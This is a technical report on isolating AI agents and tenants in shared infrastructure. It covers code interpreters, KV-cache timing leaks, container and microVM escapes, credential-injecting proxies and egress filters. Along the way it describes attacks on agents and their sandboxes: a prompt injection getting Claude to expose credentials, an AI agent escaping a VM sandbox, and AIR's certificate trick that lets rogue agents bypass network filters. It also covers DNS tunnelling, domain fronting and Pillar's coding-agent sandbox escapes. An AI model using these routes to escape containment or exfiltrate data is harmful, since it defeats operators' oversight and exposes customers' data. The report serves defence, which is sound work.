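Suppose a bakery employee uploads a file that exploits a flaw in an inline document parser and runs code in the server process. That code can use the server's database password to read the florist's documents. The ABAC rules don't stop it, because OGX itself adds the filters and the attacker's code can leave them out. The code could also copy other users' login tokens as their requests arrive.

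A flaw in a remote tool may expose much less, but this depends on what the tool holds.

| Where the attacker's code runs | What it can reach | Whose data is exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inline tool in the OGX process | The server's memory, keys and storage | Every tenant's |
| Remote code interpreter with a separate sandbox per session and no credentials | Files sent to that session | The bakery's |
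| Remote invoice tool with one database login for everyone | All invoices, and requests passing through the tool | Every tenant's |
| Remote document database | All stored chunks | Every tenant's |

The table holds only if the remote service cannot reach OGX's internal systems by another route. As SAP's case showed, an internal network that trusts every machine on it can undo that separation. A compromised remote tool can also send false results back to the model. OGX would still limit document searches to what the current user may read, but the false results could influence the answer or lead the model to call other tools.

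A code interpreter is the tool that most clearly belongs outside the shared server, because its purpose is to run unreviewed code. Older Llama Stack documentation listed one as an inline provider. The developers later removed it, and a commit message shown with Llama Stack's *Report for ollama distribution* describes its sandbox as "really weak" and a risk to the rest of the system, and recommends separate MCP servers for running code. How well such a server contains the code depends partly on kernel isolation, the subject of the next section.

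Moving tools out of the server does not protect against flaws in the server's own code. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-55178* (2025), Llama Stack before version 0.2.20 accepted unchecked parameters that could let an attacker run code remotely. The entry rates the flaw medium, at 5.3 out of 10, but successful code execution on a server holding many tenants' data would be far more serious than a medium rating implies.

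An attacker may not need to run code in the server. In OGX up to version 1.3.1, a caller could specify the address of an MCP tool server, and OGX would connect to it without checking where it led. VulnCheck's *ogx 1.3.1 Server-Side Request Forgery via MCP tool server_url* warns that the address could be an internal one, such as a cloud metadata service. OGX already had a check against private addresses but did not apply it to this field. The default starter configuration requires no login, so anyone who could reach a server running it could try this.

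The flaw, rated 8.7, became public in September 2026. In early December, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-85666* (2026) listed no fixed version and no known exploitation. Until there is a fix, operators can require a login and block the server's connections to internal addresses it does not need.

A company that does not want to trust one process with everyone's data can run a separate OGX server for each tenant. OGX's tool for managing servers on Kubernetes supports this, though running separate servers loses much of the saving from sharing. Separate servers also need network restrictions. *CVE-2025-12805* (2026), an entry in Mend.io's vulnerability database, describes how earlier versions of the tool set none, so one user could reach another user's server and possibly view or change its data. Version 0.7.0 fixed this.

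If tenants share a server, the company can avoid giving it one password for all documents by having it obtain short-lived database credentials for the tenant behind each request, as in AWS's example in the previous section. An attacker inside the process could still steal the credentials of tenants using it at the time, but could not read other tenants' documents, as long as the service issuing the credentials verified each user's login itself.

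### What shared model caches reveal

Arceo and Narsing also exclude side channels, through which an attacker infers data from signals such as response times. Their third layer has such a channel if the shared model has a shared cache.

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes intermediate values for each one. Serving software often caches these values and reuses them when a later prompt starts with the same text. In a test in *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026), a model took 149.6 milliseconds to begin answering a new prompt, and 32.8 milliseconds when the cache already held its first 2,119 tokens. A tenant can therefore send guessed text and learn from a quick reply that somebody recently sent the same text.

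Reconstructing free text this way is hard if the cache stores tokens in blocks of 16, because the attacker has to guess a whole block at once. But Addagada points out that business prompts often follow a template. If the florist knows everything in the accounting assistant's prompt except an account number, a single request can test whether someone has asked about a particular account. The florist would not learn who had asked, though this might be easy to guess if the server has few tenants.

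Model providers have largely closed this channel between their direct customers. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 audit which found that 8 of 17 providers cached prompts and that 7 of these shared the cache between users. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) found no sharing between separate accounts at OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks in late 2025. The sharing reappeared when Fahey reached the same three providers through OpenRouter, which forwards many customers' requests under its own provider accounts. It stopped when customers supplied their own provider keys.

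In August 2026, *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues) found the same problem in five open-source gateways. When two customers shared a provider key, all five gateways let one customer detect the other's cached prompts at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The attacker did not need to measure response times, because the providers report how many input tokens came from the cache.

Sun and colleagues did not test OGX, but an OGX server with one OpenAI key for all tenants has the same arrangement, since OpenAI treats them as a single customer. If OGX passes on the reported counts, its tenants could probably detect each other's prompts even if the gate works perfectly, because the gate controls which documents enter a prompt and the leak comes from what the provider stores afterwards.

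So far the attack is much better at confirming a guess than at reading unknown text. On one commercial service, Sun and colleagues recovered an eight-word sequence they had planted, with only four candidates for each word. This took 258 requests, including controls. They estimate that 2,048 candidates per word would take 98,370 requests, and they found no stable production setting for extracting arbitrary text.

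Timing attacks also become less reliable on a busy server. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured the gap between cached and uncached response times relative to their normal variation. It fell from 0.78 to 0.21 when two extra programs sent requests to a live server. Abu Bakar does not consider server load a defence, and it would not affect an attacker who can read the provider's token counts.

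The remedy is to keep a separate cache for each tenant. A company running its own model with vLLM, a common serving program, can add a secret value for each tenant to the cache's keys, so identical prompts from different tenants no longer match. Sun and colleagues estimate that with complete separation, processing prompts would cost 2.3 to 3.1 times as much as with a shared cache. Sharing only the public opening of the prompt, such as standard instructions and tool descriptions, would add 1.7 to 2.5% to the shared-cache cost.

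Separating tenants' caches is harder with an outside provider. OpenAI separates caches by organisation, and customers cannot create additional organisations themselves. Anthropic separates them by workspace but allows only 100 workspaces per organisation. A company with thousands of tenants would need them to bring their own provider accounts, or would have to run its own model for prompts whose existence is confidential.

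## Isolating executed code: containers, gVisor and microVMs on Kubernetes

Once a company has moved its code interpreter out of the shared server, it has to choose what the code will run in. One option on Kubernetes is Agent Sandbox, an open-source project that Google presented in November 2025 and that a Kubernetes working group develops. An agent usually needs a single container that keeps its name, network address and files while the agent works. A company could build this from three older components for every agent, but managing the result at scale would be an "operational nightmare" (Kubernetes, 2026). Agent Sandbox provides such a container as one kind of object, called a Sandbox.

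Despite its name, a Sandbox may be an ordinary container. Red Hat (2026), which ships its own build of the software, explains that Sandboxes do not require any particular isolation technology. An administrator adds hardware-level isolation by setting one field in a template.

### A hardened sandbox, setting by setting

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) uses Agent Sandbox in a reference architecture for agents on Kubernetes. The design assumes an attacker already controls everything the agent does, including the code it writes. It includes an example configuration for the sandbox that runs this code.

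| Setting | What it does | Threat it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate kernel (gVisor or Kata) | Keeps the code from calling the machine's own kernel directly | Escape through a kernel flaw |
| No cluster credential | Leaves out the token that Kubernetes normally places in a pod | Use of the cluster's control interface |
| Non-root user | Runs the code without administrator rights | Flaws that only root can exploit |
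| Dropped capabilities, no privilege escalation | Removes the separate powers into which Linux divides root's authority, and stops programs from regaining them | Capture of network traffic, changes to system settings |
| System-call filter | Blocks calls that ordinary programs rarely need | Kernel flaws behind those calls |
| Read-only files, with 512 MB of scratch space | Lets the code save its work but not alter installed programs | Tampered programs that run later in the session |
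| Limits of one processor core and 1 GB of memory | Stops the code from using up the machine | Slow or crashing neighbours |
| Image fixed by its digest, a fingerprint of its contents | Starts exactly the image that somebody approved | A swapped image |
| One sandbox per session | Deletes everything when the session ends | Data left for the next user |

Some of these settings would have blocked steps in the earlier cases. Replicate's model containers could capture network traffic because they had privileges that this configuration removes. The non-root setting is weaker than it looks. SAP had the same rule, but Wiz's researchers could still choose the network proxy's user ID in their job description. In Podala Narasimha's architecture, a separate tool server requests the sandboxes, so the agent cannot directly change their settings.

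Even without a cluster credential, code in a sandbox can still get the machine's cloud credentials from the metadata service, as Wiz's code did at Hugging Face. Blocking that access requires a network rule. Podala Narasimha's sandboxes normally have no outgoing internet access, and Google Cloud's managed version of Agent Sandbox denies network access by default.

The architecture is carefully designed, but Podala Narasimha reports no attack tests or performance measurements. It is also easier to build on some clouds than on others. Google's Kubernetes service offers gVisor as a managed option, and Microsoft's offers Kata. Amazon's offers neither, so its customers have to install and patch the isolation software themselves.

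### Which kernel handles the system calls

A program makes a system call to open a file or send data, and a kernel handles the call. Containers, gVisor and microVMs differ mainly in which kernel handles these calls.

Code in an ordinary container makes system calls directly to the host machine's kernel. That kernel restricts which files and processes the container can see, how much memory and processor time it can use, and which system calls it can make. An attacker who uses those calls to take control of the kernel can remove the limits and reach every other container on the machine.

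gVisor, developed at Google, puts a second kernel in between. Abudraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage*, describe its two main parts. The Sentry is a program that reimplements much of the Linux kernel and handles most of the container's system calls itself. It is largely in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors. A separate process, the Gofer, handles files. Code in the sandbox therefore reaches far less of the host's kernel, though the Sentry still depends on that kernel to run. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* rates gVisor's isolation as weaker than full virtualization for this reason, and the 2025 paper adds that some programs do not work because gVisor lacks certain system calls.

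Kata Containers starts a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel for each pod and runs the pod's containers inside it. Kata needs a program called a virtual machine monitor to create the machine and emulate its disk and network card. Firecracker is one monitor Kata can use, and some sandbox providers use it directly. Kata and Firecracker both rely on KVM, the part of the host's Linux kernel that controls the processor's virtualization features.

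An attacker who takes over the kernel inside a microVM needs another flaw in the monitor, KVM or the processor to escape. Firecracker emulates only a few devices, which leaves less code to attack. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) explains that a companion program, the jailer, also confines each monitor in case an attacker breaks out of the virtual machine.

### What the stronger boundaries cost

Firecracker's best-known figures are a start-up time of 125 milliseconds and less than 5 MB of memory overhead, but both date from its early years. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) repeats them but warns that they do not apply to other microVMs, including Docker's own. *Tracekit Box* (2026) puts Firecracker's boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. The 5 MB excludes the memory that the guest kernel and its programs use. DeepSeek's test machine ran a quarter as many microVMs as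 containers, which is a better guide to total memory use.

How much gVisor slows code down depends on what the code does. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment in which gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads about 20 to 40% slower. These delays barely mattered there because a model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to reply. They would matter more for an agent that spends its time searching large files.

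Virtual machines are faster than ordinary containers at some operations. Wu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ParaCell*, timed a very simple system call at 96 nanoseconds in a Kata-style container and 404 in an ordinary one. Every call from the ordinary container enters the host's kernel, where the researchers had turned on protections against processor side channels, while the virtual machine's guest kernel handles the call without entering the host's.

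Some memory-heavy programs, however, ran up to 50% slower in the virtual machine because the processor has to translate memory addresses twice. For speed, virtual machines also tend to receive memory in blocks of 2 MB instead of 4 KB, which wasted 23.3% of memory on average in Wu and colleagues' recordings of a coding agent. Wu and colleagues built a competitor to Kata, so they had reason to look for its weaknesses. More ordinary jobs may not slow down at all. Docker's author built the same website in 104.6 seconds on a laptop and 88.6 seconds in a microVM, and attributes the difference to normal variation.

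The performance overhead rises sharply if the company runs microVMs on rented servers that are themselves virtual machines. This nested virtualization makes many operations pass through both layers. Wu and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which it increased container start-up time by 114% and cut the throughput of I/O-heavy programs by a factor of up to 4.3. The alternative is to rent whole physical machines.

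This is one reason a team at Amazon chose ordinary containers for a service that created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks to train coding agents (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Sandman*). The model's code runs as root, without a system-call filter, on a kernel it shares with other workloads. Yan and colleagues note that microVMs would require physical machines or nested virtualization, and that gVisor only partly supports the packet filter behind their rules for outgoing traffic. They do not claim protection against a malicious neighbour. Ordinary containers are a defensible choice for one company's training jobs, but would be a poor one for a platform that runs strangers' code beside customers' data.

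Their timings also show that the kernel boundary is not necessarily the main source of delay. Creating a single sandbox took 2.2 seconds without network rules and 3.7 seconds with them, and the extra 1.5 seconds is longer than Firecracker takes to boot. When 10,000 requests arrived together, Sandman took 308 seconds to deliver every sandbox and a tuned installation of Agent Sandbox took 547. Kubernetes' shared services, which assign each pod a machine and a network address, take up much of that time.

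### Escapes from containers

In November 2025, developers published fixes for three flaws in runc, the program that starts containers for Docker and Kubernetes. Linux presents many kernel settings as files, and runc hides the dangerous ones by placing a harmless file over them. One flaw lets an attacker replace the harmless file with a link to a dangerous one, which runc then makes writable from inside the container. CNCF (2025), the foundation that oversees Kubernetes, warns that an attacker could use any of the three flaws to take over the machine, and perhaps then the whole cluster.

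To exploit these flaws, an attacker has to influence how the container starts, for example by supplying an image or build file. Code that an agent writes inside a running container with an approved image can't do this. The flaws were therefore most dangerous for platforms that build or run customers' own images, as Hugging Face, Replicate and Smithery did.

AWS said the flaws did not put its customers at risk from one another, because it "does not consider containers a security boundary" and does not use them to separate customers (AWS's *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025)). Yan and colleagues' choice is consistent with this, since their sandboxes hold Amazon's own training tasks.

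Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw from spring 2026, was worse for shared machines because it required no special image. *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) explains that an attacker with permission to read a file could change it four bytes at a time in the kernel's page cache, which holds copies of recently used files in memory. Containers made from the same image layers share these copies, so one tenant could alter a program that another tenant's container would then run. A read-only file system would not have prevented this, because the attack changed only the copy in memory.

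E2B, which sells sandboxes built on Firecracker, says Copy Fail did not affect them because each sandbox has its own kernel and page cache. E2B has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim follows from the design. An attacker could have used Copy Fail to become root inside a sandbox, but would then have needed a second flaw to escape it.

### Escapes from virtual machines

Januscape, disclosed on 6 July 2026, is one such second flaw and had been in KVM for 16 years. According to the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*, an attacker inside one virtual machine could use it to take control of the host and every other virtual machine there. Arnold (2026) writes more cautiously in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* that the published demonstration only crashes the host and that some reports claim a full exploit exists.

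To use Januscape, an attacker needs root in a virtual machine whose host offers it nested virtualization. Operators can therefore block the attack by turning nested virtualization off, unless they need it to run microVMs on rented virtual machines. Even then, code inside a microVM shouldn't be able to use Januscape directly, as long as the operator doesn't offer virtualization inside the microVM too. Code that has already escaped into the rented machine could attack the cloud provider's host.

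The Hacker News (2026) reports that the researcher behind Januscape had also published the first public escape from a KVM virtual machine on Arm processors in June. In July, SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reported that researchers had used a Linux flaw to get an AI agent out of a local virtual machine.

In January 2026 AWS disclosed a flaw in Firecracker's jailer that could let an attacker overwrite files on the host. In April AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) described another Firecracker flaw that might let a root user in a microVM run code on the host. The second flaw affected only an optional type of virtual device, required further conditions for code execution, and did not affect any AWS service.

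Both Januscape and the April flaw require root inside the virtual machine, so running the code as an ordinary user helps even when the virtual machine has its own kernel. Docker decided against this for its microVMs because coding agents have to install packages and build containers. Its approach is more convenient but relies entirely on the microVM boundary.

On this evidence, the microVM is the stronger boundary. Code in a default container could use Copy Fail without modification, whereas the hypervisor flaws depended on features that operators can usually leave off.

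### Leaks between neighbours on one machine

An attacker may be able to read another tenant's data without escaping its sandbox. Processors predict which instructions come next and start executing them early. They discard the results of a wrong prediction, but the work leaves traces in the processor's caches, which a program can detect by timing its own memory accesses.

VMScape, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in September 2025, exploits the branch predictor, the part of the processor that makes these guesses. According to the researchers' summary, reproduced by Openwall (2025), the predictor on all AMD Zen processors cannot distinguish the host's code from a virtual machine's. An attacker's virtual machine can therefore train it to guess wrongly while the host is running, in a way that exposes the host's memory. Kaspersky reports that the attack reads 32 bytes per second on a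 Zen 4 processor. At that rate, copying a gigabyte would take about a year, but copying a 256-bit encryption key would take one second once the attacker had found it. Intel (2025) says Linux updates contain protections.

Other work from 2025 found leaks between virtual machines that do not depend on VMScape. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) tested processors automatically for 88 machine-days. It found that one virtual machine on an AMD processor could infer any bit of memory that another had recently used. The Hacker News (2025) describes L1TF Reloaded, an attack in which researchers combined an old processor flaw with a common code pattern to read memory from virtual machines on public clouds.

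A slower but simpler leak comes from storage. Abudraham and colleagues timed how long a sandbox took to read certain files. A fast read meant that the file was already in the host's page cache, probably because a neighbouring sandbox had just used it. They found this signal between ordinary containers, gVisor sandboxes and Kata virtual machines whenever the sandboxes shared files that the host cached. It became much weaker or disappeared when each sandbox had its own disk device or bypassed the host's cache. Isolation therefore depends on the operator's choice of storage as well as the choice of kernel.

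Abudraham and colleagues could distinguish several user and administrator actions on a WordPress website but could not read its contents. For the accounting company, such a leak might show that the florist was busy, but not what was in its invoices. Processor leaks are more serious because they can expose keys. A company that cannot accept the risk can install updates quickly and give each tenant a separate physical machine, though this gives up most of the savings from sharing.

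### When a sandbox serves a second session

The boundaries described so far all separate sandboxes that run at the same time. Reusing one sandbox for a second session creates a different risk, because the first session may have left something behind.

Operators reuse sandboxes mainly to save time. According to Cloud Native Now's *Kubernetes Builds a Sandbox CRD for AI Agents*, starting a new pod takes about a second, which Agent Sandbox's maintainers consider too long for an agent, so they offer warm pools of pods that are already running when a request arrives. This is safe if every pod in the pool is new, but becomes dangerous when an operator returns used pods to it.

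Sandman can reuse sandboxes for grading a model's work. Yan and colleagues found that the usual commands for restoring a code repository did not restore the whole environment, because tests could also change installed packages, home directories or the time zone, among other things. Sandman records this state at the start and afterwards either restores it or deletes the pod. It uses a pod at most eight times, and retires it earlier if its result contradicts a previous one.

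These rules are stricter than a simple cleanup, but they cover only what Sandman recorded. If $M$ is everything that code in the sandbox can change and $B$ is everything that the reset restores, the next session may find anything in

$$M \setminus B,$$

that is, whatever the code can change and the reset misses. Deleting the sandbox avoids having to list $B$ correctly.

Snapshots offer a faster way to start fresh. A snapshot is a saved copy of a running sandbox's memory. Sivaraman and colleagues found that the time to restore one grew steadily with its size $S$ in megabytes:

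$$T \approx 0.32 + 0.0031\,S \ \text{seconds}.$$

A 100 MB snapshot would therefore be ready in about 0.6 seconds. But every copy contains whatever was in memory when the operator took the snapshot, including any password or customer file. Tenants can safely share Readie's snapshots because these contain only software packages, but they can't safely share a snapshot of one customer's unfinished session.

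Disks raise the same problem over a longer period. Agent Sandbox templates can include persistent storage, so that an agent keeps its files after a break (Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*). The operator has to make sure the disk never goes to another tenant. Even a disk that returns to the same user may carry a file that an attacker planted in an earlier session.

| System | What it keeps or reuses | Published rule |
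| --- | --- | --- |
| Readie | Snapshots containing packages | Makes a new copy for each request and destroys it afterwards |
| Sandman | Grading sandboxes, as an option | Restores the recorded state or deletes the pod; eight uses at most |
| DeepSeek's DSec | Containers for short tasks | "Best-effort cleanup" between tasks |
| Docker Sandboxes | The user's project folder | Deletion removes the image cache inside the microVM |
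| Podala Narasimha's architecture | Nothing from a used sandbox | One sandbox per session |

A rule of one sandbox per session works only if sandboxes are reliably deleted. In a stress test of Sandman, requests that timed out or were cancelled by callers left behind 5,904 pods that disappeared only when the test ended. Sandman now tracks such pods and either deletes them or returns them unused to its pool. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) describes a simpler safeguard in Agent Sandbox, which deletes a sandbox at a fixed time regardless of what the agent is doing.

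When sandboxes handle customers' data, deleting each one after its session is better than resetting it, and warm pools and clean snapshots remove most of the delay in starting a new one. Careful resets make more sense for jobs like Sandman's, where all the sandboxes belong to one company.

### What passes through the boundary by design

A stronger boundary does not limit what code can do with resources the operator lets it access, such as AgentCore's credentials or ChatGPT's package repository.

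Docker's microVMs share the user's project folder with the laptop so the agent can edit it. The folder may contain Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a developer commits code. An agent inside the microVM can change a hook, which will later run on the laptop with the developer's permissions. Docker recommends reviewing the folder like a contribution from a stranger. Users can also restrict which websites the microVM can reach, but if they allow GitHub, the agent can publish stolen data there as well as download code.

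The control channel needs protection too. Each of Amazon's Sandman sandboxes runs a small server that receives commands from the training program. Early versions of the server required no password, and Yan and colleagues found that an unrelated pod on the same network could run commands in other sandboxes. A microVM with the same open server would have been just as exposed. Sandman now requires a different token for each sandbox and restricts which machines may connect.

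Operators also have to test that their restrictions are in force. When Yan and colleagues checked six pods labelled as having no outgoing network access, all six could reach the internet, because the software that created them had never installed the rule.

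## Keeping the agent loop and its credentials outside the sandbox

On AgentCore, code in a microVM could steal the execution role's credentials because AWS supplied them inside the microVM. An operator can avoid this by keeping secrets, and often the agent loop too, outside the sandbox.

In the simpler layout, the whole agent runs inside the sandbox, so the loop and its keys are in the same environment as the code the model writes. In the alternative, the loop runs outside the sandbox and calls it as a tool. Docker's sandboxes combine the two by running the agent inside the microVM and keeping its keys outside.

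### A runtime with no internal boundary

The simpler layout is weakest in local agents, which people install on their own computers. One of these, OpenClaw, can use the command line, files, browser, stored passwords and messaging apps of whoever starts it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* that every part of such a runtime has the same privileges as the whole. A mistake in a minor component, such as the one that writes error messages, can therefore be as serious as a mistake in the one that runs commands.

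Zhang and colleagues looked for such mistakes in OpenClaw's source code without running it. They first mapped the places where the runtime turns untrusted input into privileged action, and derived five categories of flaw from the map. They then wrote 47 search rules for Semgrep and 30 for CodeQL, two programs that scan source code for risky patterns.

To test the rules, they collected the 602 security advisories that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. They dropped 130 because they could not find the code change that fixed the flaw, and 26 because the affected files contained no JavaScript or TypeScript. Of the remaining 446, 12 were critical and 134 were high severity. Authorization bypasses were the largest group, with 77 advisories. The researchers wrote their rules from the 229 advisories published before April and tested them on the 217 later ones.

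| Scanner | Detected with standard rules | Detected with the new rules added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semgrep | 47 of 217 (21.7%) | 145 of 217 (66.8%) |
| CodeQL | 30 of 217 (13.8%) | 163 of 217 (75.1%) |

These detection rates are probably too high. A flaw counted as detected if the scanner flagged anything in a file that the fix later changed, even an unrelated line. The new rules flag so much code that they will sometimes flag the right file by chance. On the current OpenClaw code, they produced 3,473 findings in Semgrep and 3,756 in CodeQL, and only 6 of the 50 that the researchers checked were correct.

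The advisories are more informative about the layout. An attacker could exploit some of the flaws even if the model refused every dangerous request. In one, the runtime wrote a Telegram address, presumably containing an access token, into an error message. However, the number of advisories also depends on how many people were looking for flaws. The study tested no other agent and did not estimate how many of the flaws would have been harmless in a runtime whose parts had separate privileges.

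### How Anthropic moved the loop out

Anthropic has run the agent loop both inside and outside the sandbox for Managed Agents, a service that runs long tasks for customers. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, its engineers first put the loop, the session's history and Claude's code in one container. This was easy to build because the agent could edit files directly and the engineers didn't have to design connections between services. But the credentials were in the same container, so a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment to expose them. An attacker with those credentials could start new sessions without restrictions.

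Anthropic now runs the loop outside the container. The loop sends the sandbox a tool name and an input, and gets text back. A separate session log records everything that happens. Customers' OAuth tokens for MCP tools are stored in a vault that neither the sandbox nor the loop can access. When Claude calls one of these tools, a proxy receives a token tied to the session, fetches the matching credentials from the vault and contacts the outside service.

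For Git, Anthropic instead uses a repository's access token to copy the repository into the new sandbox, and then "wire[s] it into the local git remote" so that Claude can upload changes without handling the token. Anthropic does not say where the token is kept afterwards. If it were in the repository's settings, code in the sandbox could read it, which the design is meant to prevent.

Anthropic considered giving the sandbox tokens with narrow permissions instead. It objects that this assumes Claude cannot do certain things with a limited token, and that such assumptions get less safe as models improve. That is a good reason to remove tokens from the sandbox, but giving the proxy powerful tokens would still be risky, because sandboxed code may be able to make the proxy use them.

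### One request through a credential-adding proxy

Vercel's sandboxes keep credentials in a firewall on the host machine, outside the microVM. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) explains how the firewall adds them to requests. For example, code in the bakery's sandbox might need to fetch invoices from the accounting company's invoice service over TLS, the encryption protocol that HTTPS uses. A TLS server proves its identity with a certificate, which the client accepts if it trusts the certificate authority that issued it.

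1. The company tells the firewall to add a key to requests for the invoice service. The firewall creates a certificate authority for this sandbox alone and adds it to the authorities the sandbox trusts.
2. The code sends an ordinary request without a key.
3. The host redirects the connection to the firewall. Code in the microVM cannot change or switch off this step.
4. The firewall reads the server's name, which the client sends unencrypted at the start of the connection, and checks it against the list of allowed destinations.
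5. The firewall answers in place of the invoice service, with a certificate from the sandbox's own authority, and decrypts the request.
6. If the request fits the company's rule, the firewall adds the key, replacing any key that the code supplied.
7. The firewall opens a second encrypted connection to the real invoice service and forwards the request.

Docker and Cloudflare use the same method. Docker keeps the keys in the keychain on the developer's computer, where a proxy adds them to outgoing requests. Cloudflare (2026) also creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox and lets operators replace a key centrally, and the change applies from the next request.

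The main benefit is that malicious code won't find a long-lived secret even if it copies every file and setting in the sandbox. The attacker loses access when the sandbox stops, unlike with the credentials stolen on AgentCore.

### What code can still do through the proxy

Code in the sandbox can still send requests and let the proxy authenticate them. Let $P(k)$ be the set of requests that key $k$ authorizes, and $F$ the set of requests to which the proxy will add the key. Code that has stolen the key can make any request in $P(k)$. Code behind the proxy can make only those in

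$$P(k) \cap F,$$

and only while the sandbox is running. If $F$ covers everything the key permits, an attacker can do the same damage as before during that time.

For example, @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃* reports that Docker connects the sandbox to the program that holds a developer's SSH keys, so that the coding agent can upload its work. Developers use these keys to log in to other machines. Malicious code cannot copy a key through this connection, but it can log in with one. Like Hardy's compiler, the proxy is a deputy that has to check what it is doing and for whom.

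The most important thing for a proxy to check is the destination, because sending a key to the wrong server exposes the key. A flaw in Docker's proxy allowed this until 30 November 2026. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* describes an attack that used a kit, which is a packaged configuration for an agent. After a developer had approved the kit once, a later update sent the developer's real key to the attacker.

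IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* explains that Docker recorded the approved destinations at first, but on later runs checked only whether the developer had approved the service, such as Anthropic or GitHub. The log showed an ordinary allowed connection, with no record that the proxy had added a key. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports that the flaw affected 13 services in versions from 0.43.0 until 0.55.0, which fixed it by enforcing the approved destinations. The published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation.

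The proxy should also check the method and path, so that code allowed to submit a report cannot delete one. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* warns that a path or method rule on its platform determines only which requests receive the key. Other requests to the same allowed domain still go through without it. Code could then attach an attacker's key and upload the bakery's data to the attacker's account at the same service. To prevent this, the company has to add a final rule that rejects all other requests to that domain.

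NVIDIA's OpenShell closes this gap for model calls by removing any credential the agent supplies before adding the real one. It also lets only particular programs in the sandbox reach each permitted destination. This restriction helps only if OpenShell identifies programs reliably, which Vercel's relay for host tools failed to do.

Neither of these checks separates tenants. If the invoice service's key covers all customers, a request with the florist's customer number passes both, because it goes to the right server with the right method. Vercel can forward requests to a proxy that the accounting company runs, with a signed token that identifies the team, project and sandbox they came from. The token does not identify the customer, so the company has to record which sandbox belongs to the bakery. By default, a proxy built with Vercel's software accepts requests from every sandbox in the same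 project, which could include the florist's.

A safer arrangement is to store a separate key for each customer and have the proxy select the key by session, as Anthropic's proxy does with its vault. If the bakery's session requested the florist's invoices, the request would carry the bakery's key, and the invoice service could refuse it.

### Egress filters and the AIR finding

Even a sandbox without keys usually contains customer data, so operators also limit where it can send traffic, but these egress filters have gaps. Vercel allows unrestricted internet access unless the operator chooses a stricter setting. If the operator allows only certain IP address ranges, code in the sandbox can still look up any domain name and could leak data through those lookups (DNS tunnelling).

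A filter based on server names has a different weakness, domain fronting. For most allowed domains, Vercel's firewall reads the name at the start of the connection and does not decrypt the rest, so code can give an allowed name there and a different one inside the encrypted request. This works if both sites share infrastructure that accepts the mismatch. The company can prevent it by having the firewall decrypt the requests and correct the name.

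In October 2026 the security startup AIR published a way to use certificates to bypass the filter. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that AIR's researchers designed a certificate that code in the sandbox could send to an approved server. When the server processed the certificate, it sent a request containing data from the sandbox to a server that the attacker controlled. The sandbox itself contacted only the approved server, so the filter did not block the traffic.

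This resembles server-side request forgery, except that the deputy is a third party's server. Vercel and its customer may both be unable to change how that server handles certificates. According to AIR, Vercel said it needed time because it was not yet clear how to patch the flaw. Vercel did not immediately comment to Smalley. AIR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out.

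The finding does not weaken the case for keeping credentials outside the sandbox, because a key that never enters it cannot leak this way, although invoices and other files inside it can.

### Files that trusted programs use later

Separating trusted programs from the sandbox also fails if those programs later act on files that came from it. Researchers at the security company Pillar found this problem in four coding agents that run on developers' computers: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven cases. In most of them, the agent only wrote a file that it was allowed to write, and an editor extension or another program outside the sandbox then ran the file or followed its settings with the developer's full permissions.

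| What went wrong | Products | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programs outside the sandbox trusted project files the agent had changed | Cursor (three cases), Antigravity (one) | Cursor fixed its three; Google downgraded the other |
| The agent could reach a powerful background service | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Fixed |
| A list of safe commands checked only the command's name | Codex | OpenAI fixed it and paid a bounty |
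| The sandbox blocked a list of dangerous features and allowed the rest | Antigravity | Google downgraded it |

Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but considered the flaws hard to exploit, because a developer would first have to trust a malicious project. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google did not patch the flaws. Pillar replies that trusting a poisoned project is an everyday risk with coding agents. Pillar sells a product that monitors these handovers, but its reply is convincing because developers regularly open other people's code and an agent reads all of it.

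These cases involved one developer's computer, not several tenants. A hosting platform could have the same problem if a trusted service opened, built or installed files from customers' sandboxes. The damage could be greater because the service might hold credentials for many customers.

In Docker's sandboxes, supported agents share a store of skills (reusable instructions) that every sandbox can change by default, according to @IT. A skill altered in one sandbox can therefore influence the next, much as ChatGPT's containers could pass messages through their package repository. Users can turn off the shared store when they create a sandbox. They can also give the agent its own copy of the project instead of the live folder, which keeps the agent's changes away from other programs until someone reviews them.

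### Latency, lost state and complexity

Moving the loop out of the sandbox made Anthropic's agents start faster. Previously, every session waited for a container to start and copy the repository, even if it never needed to run code. Now Claude can begin answering at once, and the loop requests a container only when needed. The median wait for the first output fell by about 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by more than 90%.

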